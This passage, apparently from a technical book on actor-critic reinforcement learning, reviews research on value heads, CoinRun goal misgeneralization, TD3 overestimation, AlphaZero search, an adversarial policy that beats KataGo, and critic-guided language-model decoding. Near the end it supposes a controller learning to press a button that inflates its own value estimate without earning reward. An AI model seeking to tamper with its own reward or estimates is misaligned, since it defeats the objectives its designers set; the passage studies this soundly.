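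Later experiments have given the sceptics some support. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Adapts the Rate of Learning from Action*, tracked the small movements of mice as they learned that a cue predicted a reward. The size of a mouse's early dopamine response to reward correlated with how its behaviour developed, but not with the growth of a value-like response to the cue. The results fit a model in which dopamine sets how fast the policy changes. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic Action Prediction Errors Serve as a Value-Free Teaching Signal*, found that dopamine activity in one part of the mouse striatum tracked how unexpected a movement was. This signal strengthened repeated actions whether or not they were valuable. Amo and colleagues (2022), however, saw the dopamine response in learning mice move gradually back from the reward towards the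 cue, as TD learning predicts. Earlier experiments had mostly failed to find this shift.

Much of the disagreement is about whether animals compare values when they choose, but a critic doesn't depend on that. The pole-balancer has a critic even though its actor never compares values. Hayden and Niv could be right about choice even if the brain uses a value estimate as a teaching signal. Skinner's click is evidence against the stronger claim that the brain can do without learned predictions of reward altogether. A learner with no such predictions would get no signal from a click that comes without food, so it would have no reason to learn a new action for it. The salt lever is evidence that a cue's attraction doesn't depend only on a cached number. The evidence is best explained by several systems, of which a critic may be one.

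### Chips, estimates and value heads

Barto's comparison of the critic with secondary reinforcement holds for learning. An animal's learned value and a value head's estimate both pass from one predictor to the one before it, and both fade if the reward stops while learning continues.

The chip is easy to confuse with what the chimpanzee has learned about it. Moos could see a chip, hold it and lift an 18-pound handle to get another. In a game-playing program, the counterpart of the chip is a situation, such as being a piece ahead, and the value head's output is the program's estimate of what that situation is worth. A policy can learn to bring the situation about, but it normally doesn't receive the estimate as an input, so it can't see the number or tell which action would raise it. Bootstrapped training can still reward actions that lead to overrated situations, as it did with the box whose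 estimate someone had fixed at 0. The policy then learns to seek those situations, which is different from seeking a high estimate for its own sake.

Rats and most artificial systems also differ in where their reward comes from. A rat's reward arises inside its body, and the same salt water can be punishing one day and rewarding the next. Most artificial systems get their reward from a fixed external rule, and a value head summarizes the expected future reward as a single number. If someone changed the rule so that a formerly bad outcome scored well, the value head would keep giving the old estimate until further training corrected it. The cached value that failed to explain the rats' response to the salt lever has the same limitation. Other knowledge in the network might allow a faster response, but the value head alone would not.

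Animals also use their learned predictions while they act. The salt-starved rat went to the lever immediately because of its prediction, and a thirsty chimpanzee chose chips by what it could exchange them for. A value head used only to train the policy, like the pole-balancer's critic, plays no direct part in choosing actions.

Animals respond in different ways when learned value and current reward diverge. The overtrained rats kept pressing for pellets they would no longer eat, and the pigs played with coins while they went short of food. But the salt-starved rats went straight for a cue that all their past experience had taught them was bad, because it predicted the salt they now needed. Of these animals, the salt-starved rats came closest to pursuing reward itself in a situation that training never covered, and a stored estimate of reward explains their behavior least well.

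## A game-playing agent whose value head shares its network

The pole-balancer's critic and actor had separate weights, so the critic could influence the actor only through the TD error. Many agents that learn to play video games from the screen instead compute the policy and the value estimate from the same layers, called the shared trunk, so training the critic also changes weights that the policy uses.

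CoinRun, a simple platform game, is a well-studied example. A character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin. Collecting the coin ends the level and gives the only reward. The game generates a new layout for every level, but it always puts the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

One agent for this game receives a single image of 64 by 64 pixels and has no memory of earlier images. Five convolutional layers, which detect small visual patterns, feed two further layers, the last of which passes 512 numbers to ten output units. Nine units score the possible moves, and the tenth is the value head. Removing the value head after training would not change the nine scores, but during training its errors can change every layer below it.

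### One loss for two outputs

Agents of this kind usually learn through PPO. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the combined objective that a shared network needs:

$$L_t = \min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big) - c_1\big(V(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2 + c_2 S_t.$$

Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the average of $L_t$. The first term trains the policy, where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage of the action taken and $\rho_t$ is that action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. Clipping limits how much the objective can gain from changing the policy in one round of training. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops improving once a good action is 20% more probable than before. The middle term is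 the critic's squared prediction error, where $V_t^{\text{targ}}$ is a target computed from the rewards that followed. In the last term, $S_t$ is larger when the policy spreads its choices over more actions, which keeps the agent trying different things. The designer sets the coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$.

To see how the critic's error reaches the policy, write $h$ for the trunk's output and $\eta$ for the trunk's weights. The value head computes $V = w \cdot h + b$, and the policy head computes the move scores $z = Uh$. The critic's term then pushes the trunk's weights in the direction

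$$2c_1\,\big(V^{\text{targ}} - V\big)\left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial \eta}\right)^{\!\top} w.$$

This push changes $h$ to bring $V$ closer to its target. The policy head takes the same $h$ as input, so the move scores change too.

Suppose the trunk has a single weight of 0.5, and an input of 1 gives $h = 0.5$. The value head doubles this to get an estimate of 1, and the policy head uses it unchanged as the score for jumping. If the target is 2, $c_1$ is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, the critic's term raises the trunk's weight to 0.52. That raises the estimate to 1.04 and the score for jumping to 0.52. Jumping becomes slightly more likely, even if the agent didn't jump and jumping had nothing to do with the result.

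The proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged doesn't cover this effect, because it concerns only the baseline subtracted from the return in the policy's own term. A critic on a shared trunk can therefore alter the policy even at $\lambda = 1$. If the change makes the agent play worse, the policy's term will tend to undo it later. Separate networks avoid the problem, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues note that $c_1$ is irrelevant in their robot experiments because the policy and critic don't share parameters.

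Designers accept the interference because sharing saves computation and features that help predict success may also help in choosing moves. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the trunk may become good at predicting returns but poor at supporting the policy if the critic's loss dominates, and the critic may become inaccurate and destabilise training if the actor's loss dominates.

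### Good news and bad news on the screen

In 2020, interpretability researchers trained the ten-output agent on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps and worked out which parts of the screen affected its value estimate. The coin is the only source of reward, so the estimate amounts to the probability of finishing the level, with a small discount for time.

They split the network at a middle layer. Let $A(x)$ be that layer's activity for image $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the computation, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$. Their method, integrated gradients, turns the layer's activity up from zero to its actual level and adds up how much each unit contributes to the estimate along the way:

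$$\text{attribution}(x) = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha.$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies each unit's activity by its own gradient. The attributions add up to $V(x) - F(0)$, so they divide all of the value estimate above a fixed baseline among units and screen positions. The researchers then grouped the layer's channels into a few directions and labelled each by looking at the image patches that activated it most.

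Coins usually raised the estimate, while buzzsaws and enemies lowered it. Some mistakes were easy to trace. In one frame the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin detector. In another it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the crouching character looked like a buzzsaw. Each error lasted one frame and didn't affect play.

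The signs of the attributions did not always make sense. A buzzsaw could get positive attribution in one spot and negative attribution right beside it. The researchers suspected that this happens when objects appear together. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view, and a coin and a long wall always appear there. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both solutions give the same estimate throughout training.

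To check their labels, the researchers edited the weights of the following layer so that it ignored one direction, and tested each edited agent on 10,000 levels. Removing the buzzsaw direction raised losses to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while other failures hardly changed. Removing the direction for left-moving enemies raised losses to those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. Neither edit made the agent completely blind to the hazard in question. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent lost 32.2% of levels to them, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

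The researchers found the directions by studying the value estimate, and removing them damaged the agent's play. This is good evidence that the two heads use the same detectors. It doesn't show that the policy uses the value estimate itself, because each edit removed information from both heads at once.

### Moving the coin

In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent gets the same reward whether it learns to go to the coin or to the end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 such levels, then tested them on levels with the coin placed at random. These agents were also trained with PPO, and their actor and critic shared one convolutional network. On the new levels they still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the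 coin at random in 2% of the training levels made this failure much less common.

Langosco and colleagues then tested whether the critic's value estimates reflected the same mistake. They collected 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin, and compared the average estimates. The average was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of the pixels that most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, though Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the coin might still have had some effect.

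So far, both heads seem to favour the end of the level. To find out whether they had learned the same thing, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the character stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the actor had generalised in line with the critic, it would have stopped there or come back after passing through. Instead it kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The researchers conclude that the critic had learned to favour the wall and the actor had learned to move right, and that neither had learned to favour the coin.

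The wall test is strong evidence that this policy doesn't seek the highest value estimate. It is weaker evidence of what the policy does pursue. No training level had space beyond the wall, and a policy that kept favouring rightward moves would have produced the same 114 results as one that aimed to get as far right as possible.

An earlier version of the study relied on the 2020 attribution tools instead. On levels with a moved coin, those tools mostly gave the coin no positive attribution, and no single direction picked out coins cleanly. One of the tools' developers agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level but raised several problems with the analysis:

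- The original game paints the character's speed into a corner of the image, and the modified levels did not. The images were therefore unfamiliar in more ways than the position of the coin.
- The team had used the modified levels both to choose the important directions and to measure attribution. A coin direction could still have had some effect on the estimate without being strong enough to make the list.
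- A drop in attribution could mean that the coin detector responded less, or that later layers gave it less weight. The analysis couldn't tell these apart.
- The example images for each direction are the most extreme ones, so a direction with only a small weight on coins could still have coins in most of its examples.

None of these objections affects the comparison of 950 images, which uses the critic's output directly and doesn't require choosing directions. The wall test doesn't depend on attribution either.

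The agent from 2020 also suggests that an actor may not pursue what its critic rates highly. On ordinary levels, its value estimate rose when it saw a coin. But when Langosco's team moved the coin, this agent too ran past it unless it happened to bump into it.

Later work has repeated the behavioural result. In *CoinRun* (2023), a newly trained agent reached the end of the level and jumped up and down there indefinitely, with the coin to its left. A program that chose randomly among rightward moves collected the coin 55.5% of the time, so an agent can often get the coin by accident. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reproduced the problem in mazes where a mouse had learned to find cheese in a corner. Policies that did badly at finding the cheese after it was moved did well when the researchers scored them on reaching the corner.

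In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of the coin in a CoinRun agent's internal activity. They trained a second controller to decide, at each step, whether to follow this agent or an expert. When the controller received the screen image, it followed the expert 11.4% of the time with a coin present and never without one. When it received only the agent's second-to-last layer, it followed the expert less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without (13.4%). Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal activity didn't represent the coin at all. This evidence is indirect, since a controller may not use all the information available to it. It's also compatible with the coin detector reported in 2020 in a middle layer of a different agent, because later layers can discard what earlier ones detect.

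### Why two heads can learn different things

Langosco and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different inductive biases, the tendencies that determine which solution a learner reaches when the data allow several. In CoinRun the coin, the wall and the far right always occur together, so the training data can't show which of them either head should respond to. As in the 2-point example from the attribution study, a critic that adds 2 points for the wall and nothing for the coin also fits the training levels perfectly.

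The two heads also need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) illustrates this with an inspector on an assembly line who accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. The inspector needs to know only whether the current part is good to act well, but needs to know how many parts are left to predict the total reward still to come. A summary that keeps only what prediction requires may omit whether the current part is defective, in which case the inspector could not use it to choose correctly.

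In CoinRun, moving right is nearly always correct, and the policy can learn this without estimating the distance to the end. The critic has to estimate that distance because the value depends on it. With a reward of 10, a discount factor of 0.999 and no danger ahead, the value is 7.4 when the coin is 300 steps away and 9.7 when it is 30 steps away. The wall is a large, reliable sign that the end is near, whereas the coin covers only a few pixels.

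The two heads apply separate weights to the shared activity, and the joint loss does not require them to agree on unfamiliar screens. During training, advantages connect the heads only in situations the agent meets, which did not include the far side of the wall.

Small differences in set-up can also change which feature an agent learns to pursue. One of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, matching colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents with PPO to reach objects in mazes, tested each with 276 pairs of objects, and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. A single score per object predicted which of two the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs, so the choices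 were far from random. Agents that trained on one object and then another also kept some preference for features of the first. The current reward alone therefore doesn't determine what such an agent pursues, even when it has fully mastered the task.

### Taking the networks apart

If sharing a trunk lets the critic's error disturb the policy, separate networks should prevent it. They also stop the policy from benefiting from what the critic learns. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, tried to keep the benefit without the interference. Their method, PPG, trains a policy network and a value network separately for 32 rounds. It then trains an extra value head on the policy network, using the objective

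$$L^{\text{joint}} = L^{\text{value}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi)\big].$$

The KL term measures how far the policy's action probabilities have moved, so minimising the sum trains the network to predict value while keeping its behaviour nearly fixed. The extra head exists only to improve the features in the policy network, and it doesn't supply the baseline or choose actions.

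PPG learned faster than PPO in nearly all 16 games of Procgen, a collection that includes CoinRun. Performance fell when Cobbe and colleagues ran the value-training phase too often, which suggests that even this careful form of training disturbs the policy. They also built a single-network version that blocked the critic's error from reaching the trunk except during the value-training phases. It did almost as well as the version with two networks. The timing of the critic's influence on shared weights therefore seems to matter more than whether the weights are shared.

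Aitchison and Sweetser's *DNA* (2022) offered an explanation for the interference. In three Atari games, the policy's updates had about 12.6 times as much noise, relative to the signal, as the critic's. A noisy task can disrupt learning of a less noisy one on the same network, so training the actor can also harm the critic. DNA trains two networks, then teaches the policy network to reproduce the value network's estimates while keeping the policy's behaviour nearly fixed. It beat both PPO and PPG on five Atari games. It did worse without the teaching step, so learning to estimate value appears to help the policy network even though that network doesn't use its own value output to choose actions.

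Fully separate policy and value networks can also work. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested this design on unseen Procgen levels, with an extra head on the policy network that predicts advantages. In BigFish, it scored 17.8 on average, compared with 11.2 for PPG and 3.7 for PPO. In StarPilot, however, PPG scored 47.2 and the separate networks scored 36.4.

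Garcin and colleagues examined how separation changes the networks. They measured the mutual information between a network's internal activity and various facts about the game, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The changes below are for PPO agents in Procgen, relative to agents with a shared trunk.

| What the internal activity reveals | Separate actor | Separate critic |
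|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is on | -20% | +35% |
| The return that will follow | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one moment to the next | +23% | -48% |
| Whether two moments were consecutive | -96% | +324% |

The actor's network retained more information about actions, while the critic's retained more about value, how the game unfolds and which level was being played. Information about the level helps prediction, but it can lead a policy to memorise solutions that fail on other levels. Separate networks also outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, so the gain didn't come just from extra capacity.

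This result is hard to reconcile with the claim by Cobbe and colleagues that sharing parameters is critical in Procgen. Cobbe and colleagues trained on the full range of levels, while Garcin and colleagues trained on a limited set and tested on others. Overfitting matters more when the training levels are limited, which may explain part of the difference. Garcin and colleagues also found that training the actor to predict value helped when this training used large and varied batches of data, as PPG does.

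The separate actor's 37% increase in information about value is surprising, because it was no longer being trained to predict value. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The actor might have become better at extracting this information, or the critic might have influenced which situations the agent visited, so that the screens contained more of it. The evidence supports the second explanation, since the amount of information available on the screens rose while the share the actor extracted did not change significantly. Separating the networks removes the critic's influence through shared weights, but its estimates still enter the advantages, and PPO's usual $\lambda$ below 1 lets some of their errors through.

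More recent work tends to separate the networks or limit the critic's effect on the shared trunk. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) reports that training collapsed when the actor and critic both updated a shared transformer, and that freezing the transformer during the critic's updates prevented this. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) uses separate networks on the grounds that a policy sharing the critic's detailed features generalises poorly to new tasks.

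### A critic that learned when a diamond counts

CoinRun's critic could estimate reward while learning little about the coin, because the coin never moved. A PPO critic had more to distinguish in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent gets 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health rises or falls. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) edited one detail of a scene at a time and recorded how the critic's estimate changed.

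An agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. In 95.6% of the scenes tested, the critic's estimate was higher with both a diamond and the pickaxe than with either alone or neither. A critic that responded at random would pass this test a quarter of the time. The critic also used a shortcut, giving lower estimates when the agent carried late-game tools, apparently because they usually meant that most rewards were already gone. Swapping early and late inventories changed the estimate in the expected direction in 89.1% of pairs.

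The same agent ended 69% of its games by walking into lava. It was almost always short of food, water or energy by then, and 71.8% of the states just before the lava had a negative value estimate. The learning rule explains this behavior without any feeling, though Naderi and colleagues describe it as a kind of despair. The agent loses points when its health drops but not when it dies in lava. If the estimate is -0.05 and the game then ends with no reward, the TD error is $0 - (-0.05) = +0.05$, so the step into the lava becomes more probable. When the researchers added a penalty of 2 points for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava and collected diamonds more often.

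### The five questions for these agents

The CoinRun program computes the reward. The agent can trigger the reward by touching the coin but can't change the rule that assigns it. The critic predicts the discounted reward from finishing the level. On unfamiliar levels, however, its estimate tracked the end wall rather than the coin.

During learning, the policy uses the critic's value estimate to calculate advantages, as the pole-balancer's actor used the TD error. Because the two share a trunk, the critic's prediction error also directly changes the policy's features. The editing experiments show that features useful for predicting success were also useful for acting, though whether this training gives a policy some knowledge of reward is a separate question.

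The agent does not use the value estimate during play. The policy head computes move scores from the trunk's output, and the agent never compares the values of possible next screens.

When the value estimate no longer matched the reward, the CoinRun agent followed neither. It ran past the coin, which would have brought the reward, and through the wall, where the estimate was highest. This does not test reward-seeking separately from doing the task, because getting the coin was both the task and the source of reward. The Crafter agent comes closer to such a test, because it stepped into lava, giving up the rest of the game to avoid losing points. But it had encountered lava throughout training, so the step may have been only a habit.

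## Controllers and game players that choose actions by the critic's estimate

Some systems choose actions to maximise the critic's estimate. Some robot controllers use a policy trained to output the action the critic scores highest, and game programs such as AlphaZero compare the critic's estimates before every move. The CoinRun agent's policy was not required to maximise the estimate, so the agent could run straight past the spot its critic rated highest.

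### Following the critic's slope

A program with nine possible moves can score each one with a critic and choose the best. A robot's action is usually a set of continuous numbers, such as the torque at each joint. Even three settings for each of seven joints would give 2,187 combinations to score. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) introduced DDPG, which trains an actor to output a high-scoring action directly, without scoring every combination. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes such an actor as an approximate maximiser of the critic.

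The critic $Q_w(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and the actor $\mu_\theta(s)$ outputs a single action with no randomness. The actor's weights $\theta$ move in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\nabla_a Q_w(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\, \nabla_\theta\, \mu_\theta(s)\Big].$$

This is the deterministic policy gradient. The first factor is the slope of the critic's score, which gives the small change in the action that would raise the score fastest. The second converts that change into a change in the actor's weights. The formula contains no reward. Reward reaches the actor only through the critic, which trains towards the target

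$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{w'}\big(s', \mu_{\theta'}(s')\big),$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $w'$ and $\theta'$ are slowly updated copies of the two networks, called target networks.

Suppose a robot arm makes one push of strength $a$, between 0 and 1, and the attempt then ends. The true return is $10 - 20(a-0.4)^2$, so the best push is 0.4. The critic was trained on few pushes stronger than 0.4. It scores 0.4 correctly but overestimates stronger pushes by 16 points per unit of extra strength, so its score is $10 - 20(a-0.4)^2 + 16(a-0.4)$, which peaks at 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.01, an actor that starts at 0.4 moves as follows.

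| | Push | Critic's score | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| After one update | 0.56 | 12.0 | 9.5 |
| After two updates | 0.66 | 12.8 | 8.7 |
| Eventually, if the critic stays the same | 0.80 | 13.2 | 6.8 |

If the arm then tries a push of 0.8, it receives a reward of 6.8, and training on that result lowers the critic's score for that push. This correction is less reliable in a task with many steps, because the target $y$ includes the critic's estimate for the actor's next action, and the actor may choose that action because the critic's estimate is too high.

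### Measuring and reducing the overestimate

Random errors are enough to cause this problem. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the critic's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is +1 in three of the four equally likely combinations and -1 in the other, so it averages +0.5.

The actor in DDPG never takes an explicit maximum, but Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that it has the same overestimation bias. Their proof compares two policies, one updated by a small step along the critic's gradient and the other by a small step along the gradient of the true return. The critic rates the first policy at least as highly as the second, although the first policy's true return is no higher. So unless the critic underrates the second policy on average, it overrates the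 first, which is the one DDPG adopts.

To measure the bias, they trained DDPG for a million steps on a simulated one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared this average with the average discounted return from 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were clearly too high for both robots. In another experiment on the hopper, they varied how quickly the target networks changed. The estimates converged at every speed while the policy stayed fixed, but diverged with fast-changing targets when the policy was learning from the critic. This is good evidence that the divergence comes from the actor and critic amplifying each other's errors.

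Their method, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_{w_i'}\big(s', \mu_{\theta'}(s') + \epsilon\big).$$

Taking the minimum can make estimates too low, but these errors spread less because the actor avoids underrated actions. The small random number $\epsilon$ makes the critic give similar scores to similar actions, which removes narrow peaks that an actor could settle on. TD3 also updates the actor only once for every two critic updates, so that the critic's errors can shrink between actor updates. The actor still follows the slope of the first critic's estimate.

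On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, TD3 reached an average return of 4,372, compared with 889 for a retuned DDPG and 1,083 for PPO. When Fujimoto and colleagues stopped taking the lower of two critics' estimates, TD3's late-training average on Ant fell from 4,185 to 850. The same change slightly raised the average on another robot, HalfCheetah, from 9,533 to 9,793, so a biased critic doesn't always hurt performance. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that both overestimates and underestimates can be useful, depending on the environment.

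Researchers are still working on overestimation by critics. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) uses a larger group of critics, and *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) lowers each estimate according to its uncertainty. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to policy updates that amplify the critic's early errors, and adds a pessimistic estimate to DDPG, TD3 and a related method.

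Once a TD3 robot is trained, deleting its critic would not change how the robot moves, because training has already used the critic's estimates to adjust the actor's weights.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero does need its value estimates during play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained it on chess, shogi and Go, giving it only the rules. One network receives the board and produces a probability for each move and a value $v$, the expected result on a scale from -1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program runs many short simulations in a search tree:

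1. It starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree, favouring those with a high average value, a high probability from the network and few earlier visits.
2. When it reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network estimates its value. If the game has ended there, the rules supply the result instead.
3. The program adds this number to the average of every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.
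4. After the last simulation, it chooses a move according to how often the simulations visited each one.

A common rule for step 1 picks the move with the highest

$$\bar{V}(a) + c\, p(a)\, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)},$$

where $\bar{V}(a)$ is the move's average value so far, $p(a)$ its probability from the network, $n(a)$ its number of visits and $N$ the number of visits to the position. The constant $c$ sets how much to explore. Take $c = 1$ and $N = 10$. A move with probability 0.6, seven visits and an average value of 0.1 scores 0.34. Another with probability 0.2, two visits and an average of 0.3 scores 0.51, so the next simulation tries it, although the network first thought it a third as likely.

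During training the program plays itself and adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + k\|\theta\|^2.$$

Here $z$ is the actual result, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the share of visits each move received, $\mathbf{p}$ is the network's move probabilities, and $k$ is a constant that keeps the weights small. The value head learns from finished games, so it doesn't bootstrap from its own later estimates. The policy head learns to imitate the search, so the value head's estimates influence it too.

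AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program, and lost none of their 100 games. Its successor, MuZero, also learns to predict how the game unfolds and the reward at each step. Reversing the sign of AlphaZero's value head after training would make its next search favour losing positions, but the same change to the CoinRun agent would not affect its play.

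### Certain of winning, one move before the loss

Search can correct a bad estimate by looking further ahead, but it may fail when the value head's estimates are wrong in the same way throughout the tree. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) found such an error in KataGo, then the strongest public Go program, which uses the same kind of search. They trained an opponent purely to beat KataGo. This opponent loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move. They estimate that KataGo at this setting is much stronger than the best human players.

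The opponent wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, the value network typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million simulations per move. The policy head also contributed to the losses, because KataGo lost every game when it played from that head without search. Search should have corrected the policy head's mistakes, but it could not do so reliably while the value head rated losing positions as wins.

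KataGo's developers then added positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, which was running 65,536 simulations per move.

### Keeping a language model's critic

Language models can use the same search, with each token (a word or piece of a word) as a move. PPO trains a critic to estimate the return from unfinished text, but developers usually discard it after training. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) kept the critic and used it to steer the trained model. Their program, PPO-MCTS, builds a search tree before writing each token. The policy proposes likely tokens, the critic scores the resulting text, and the program chooses the next token according to how often the search visited each candidate. When the search reaches finished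 text, the program uses the final reward instead of the critic's estimate.

In one example, the model had to continue "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one" in a positive tone. The policy's most likely next word was "bad", which led to a negative sentence. The search looked a few words ahead and chose "person".

In tests, the search raised the share of continuations with the desired positive tone from 52% to 87%, and with the desired negative tone from 65% to 91%. Using the critic to pick the best of 50 finished texts brought almost no improvement, so the gain seems to have come from scoring unfinished text. The search also cut a measure of toxicity by about a third. For a general chatbot, average reward rose only slightly, from 1.72 to 1.75. By a simple estimate, running 50 simulations per token makes writing 100 times slower, although the program can reduce this by reusing parts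 of the tree.

Liu and colleagues also tried a version without the tree, which sampled from the policy's most probable tokens using only the critic's scores. The chatbot's average reward fell to 0.89, about half the plain policy's, probably because the critic estimates the reward expected if the policy writes the rest of the text. Choosing every token by the critic's score breaks that assumption and also ignores how probable each token is. Replacing the critic with the reward model in the tree search gave an average reward of 1.70, slightly worse than no search. Reward models usually learn from complete answers, so their scores for half-written ones are less reliable.

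Later systems mostly train a value model specifically to guide search instead of reusing one from PPO. *AlphaZero-like Tree-Search Can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng et al., 2023) applied a learned value function to trees up to 64 steps deep. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate model on 2.5 million attempts at mathematics problems to predict whether an unfinished solution would end correctly. A small language model wrote solutions in blocks of 4,096 tokens, and the search kept the most promising blocks. Accuracy on four competitions was 45.7%, compared with 39.7% for a majority vote among 256 answers. Weighting the votes by the value model's scores, without any search, gave 43.2%, so more than half of the gain came from judging finished answers.

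In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) teach a language model trained without a critic to evaluate its own solutions. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) estimates the probability that unfinished text will end safely and uses that estimate to filter a model's output. Similarly, *V-VLAPS* (2026) adds a small value head to a frozen robot-control model and uses the head to guide a tree search.

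A value model's mistakes can do more harm as the search grows. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared guided search with sampling solutions independently. On the MATH benchmark, search guided by a value model did better when each method produced one solution. Independent sampling overtook it at four solutions and was about 20 percentage points ahead at 32. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the search had at some step used the value model's scores to discard every partial solution that could still have reached the right answer. The comparison somewhat favours independent sampling, because it counts a problem as solved if any solution is correct, which rewards variety. But in a separate test of the first selection step, the value model's choices improved little, or got worse, as the number of candidates grew.

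### The five questions, and what these systems pursue

The answers to the first four questions differ among the three kinds of system.

| | TD3 robot | AlphaZero | Text guided by a PPO critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is reward computed? | In the simulator | In the rules of the game | Mainly in a scorer of finished text |
| What does the estimate predict? | The return after a given action | The result of the game | The return if the policy writes the rest |
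| What uses it during learning? | The actor and the critic's own targets | The search, which the policy head imitates | PPO's advantage estimates |
| What uses it during action? | Nothing | The search, before every move | The search, before every token |

The fifth question is what a system pursues when the critic's estimate differs from the true reward. All three systems tend towards situations or actions that the critic rates highly. The actor in the arm example moved from a return of 10 to one of 6.8, and KataGo kept choosing positions that it was about to lose. Neither result would make sense if the system were tracking the true reward. An estimate that a system maximises therefore works much more like a goal than the CoinRun critic's estimate did, at least in AlphaZero, where changing the estimate immediately changes which move the system chooses.

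This is still different from wanting the reward signal. If a button beside the board made the scoring program record a win, AlphaZero's search couldn't include pressing it, because the network receives only the board and the tree contains only legal moves. If pressing it were a legal move during training, the value head would learn to predict a win after a press, and the search could then find routes to the button that hadn't appeared in any training game. This would resemble reward-seeking much more than the pole-balancer's habits do, but it would depend on the critic having learned that the button leads to reward.

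If a button instead forced AlphaZero's value head to output +1, the value head would not learn to rate the press highly, because it trains on game results, which the press would not improve. A TD3 robot's critic, however, trains partly on later estimates. If the robot hit a similar button by accident and inflated both critics' next estimates, the false number would enter the target $y$, and the actor would learn to press the button again. Bootstrapping could thus teach a controller to raise its own estimate without gaining any extra reward.

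## The critic in language models trained with PPO

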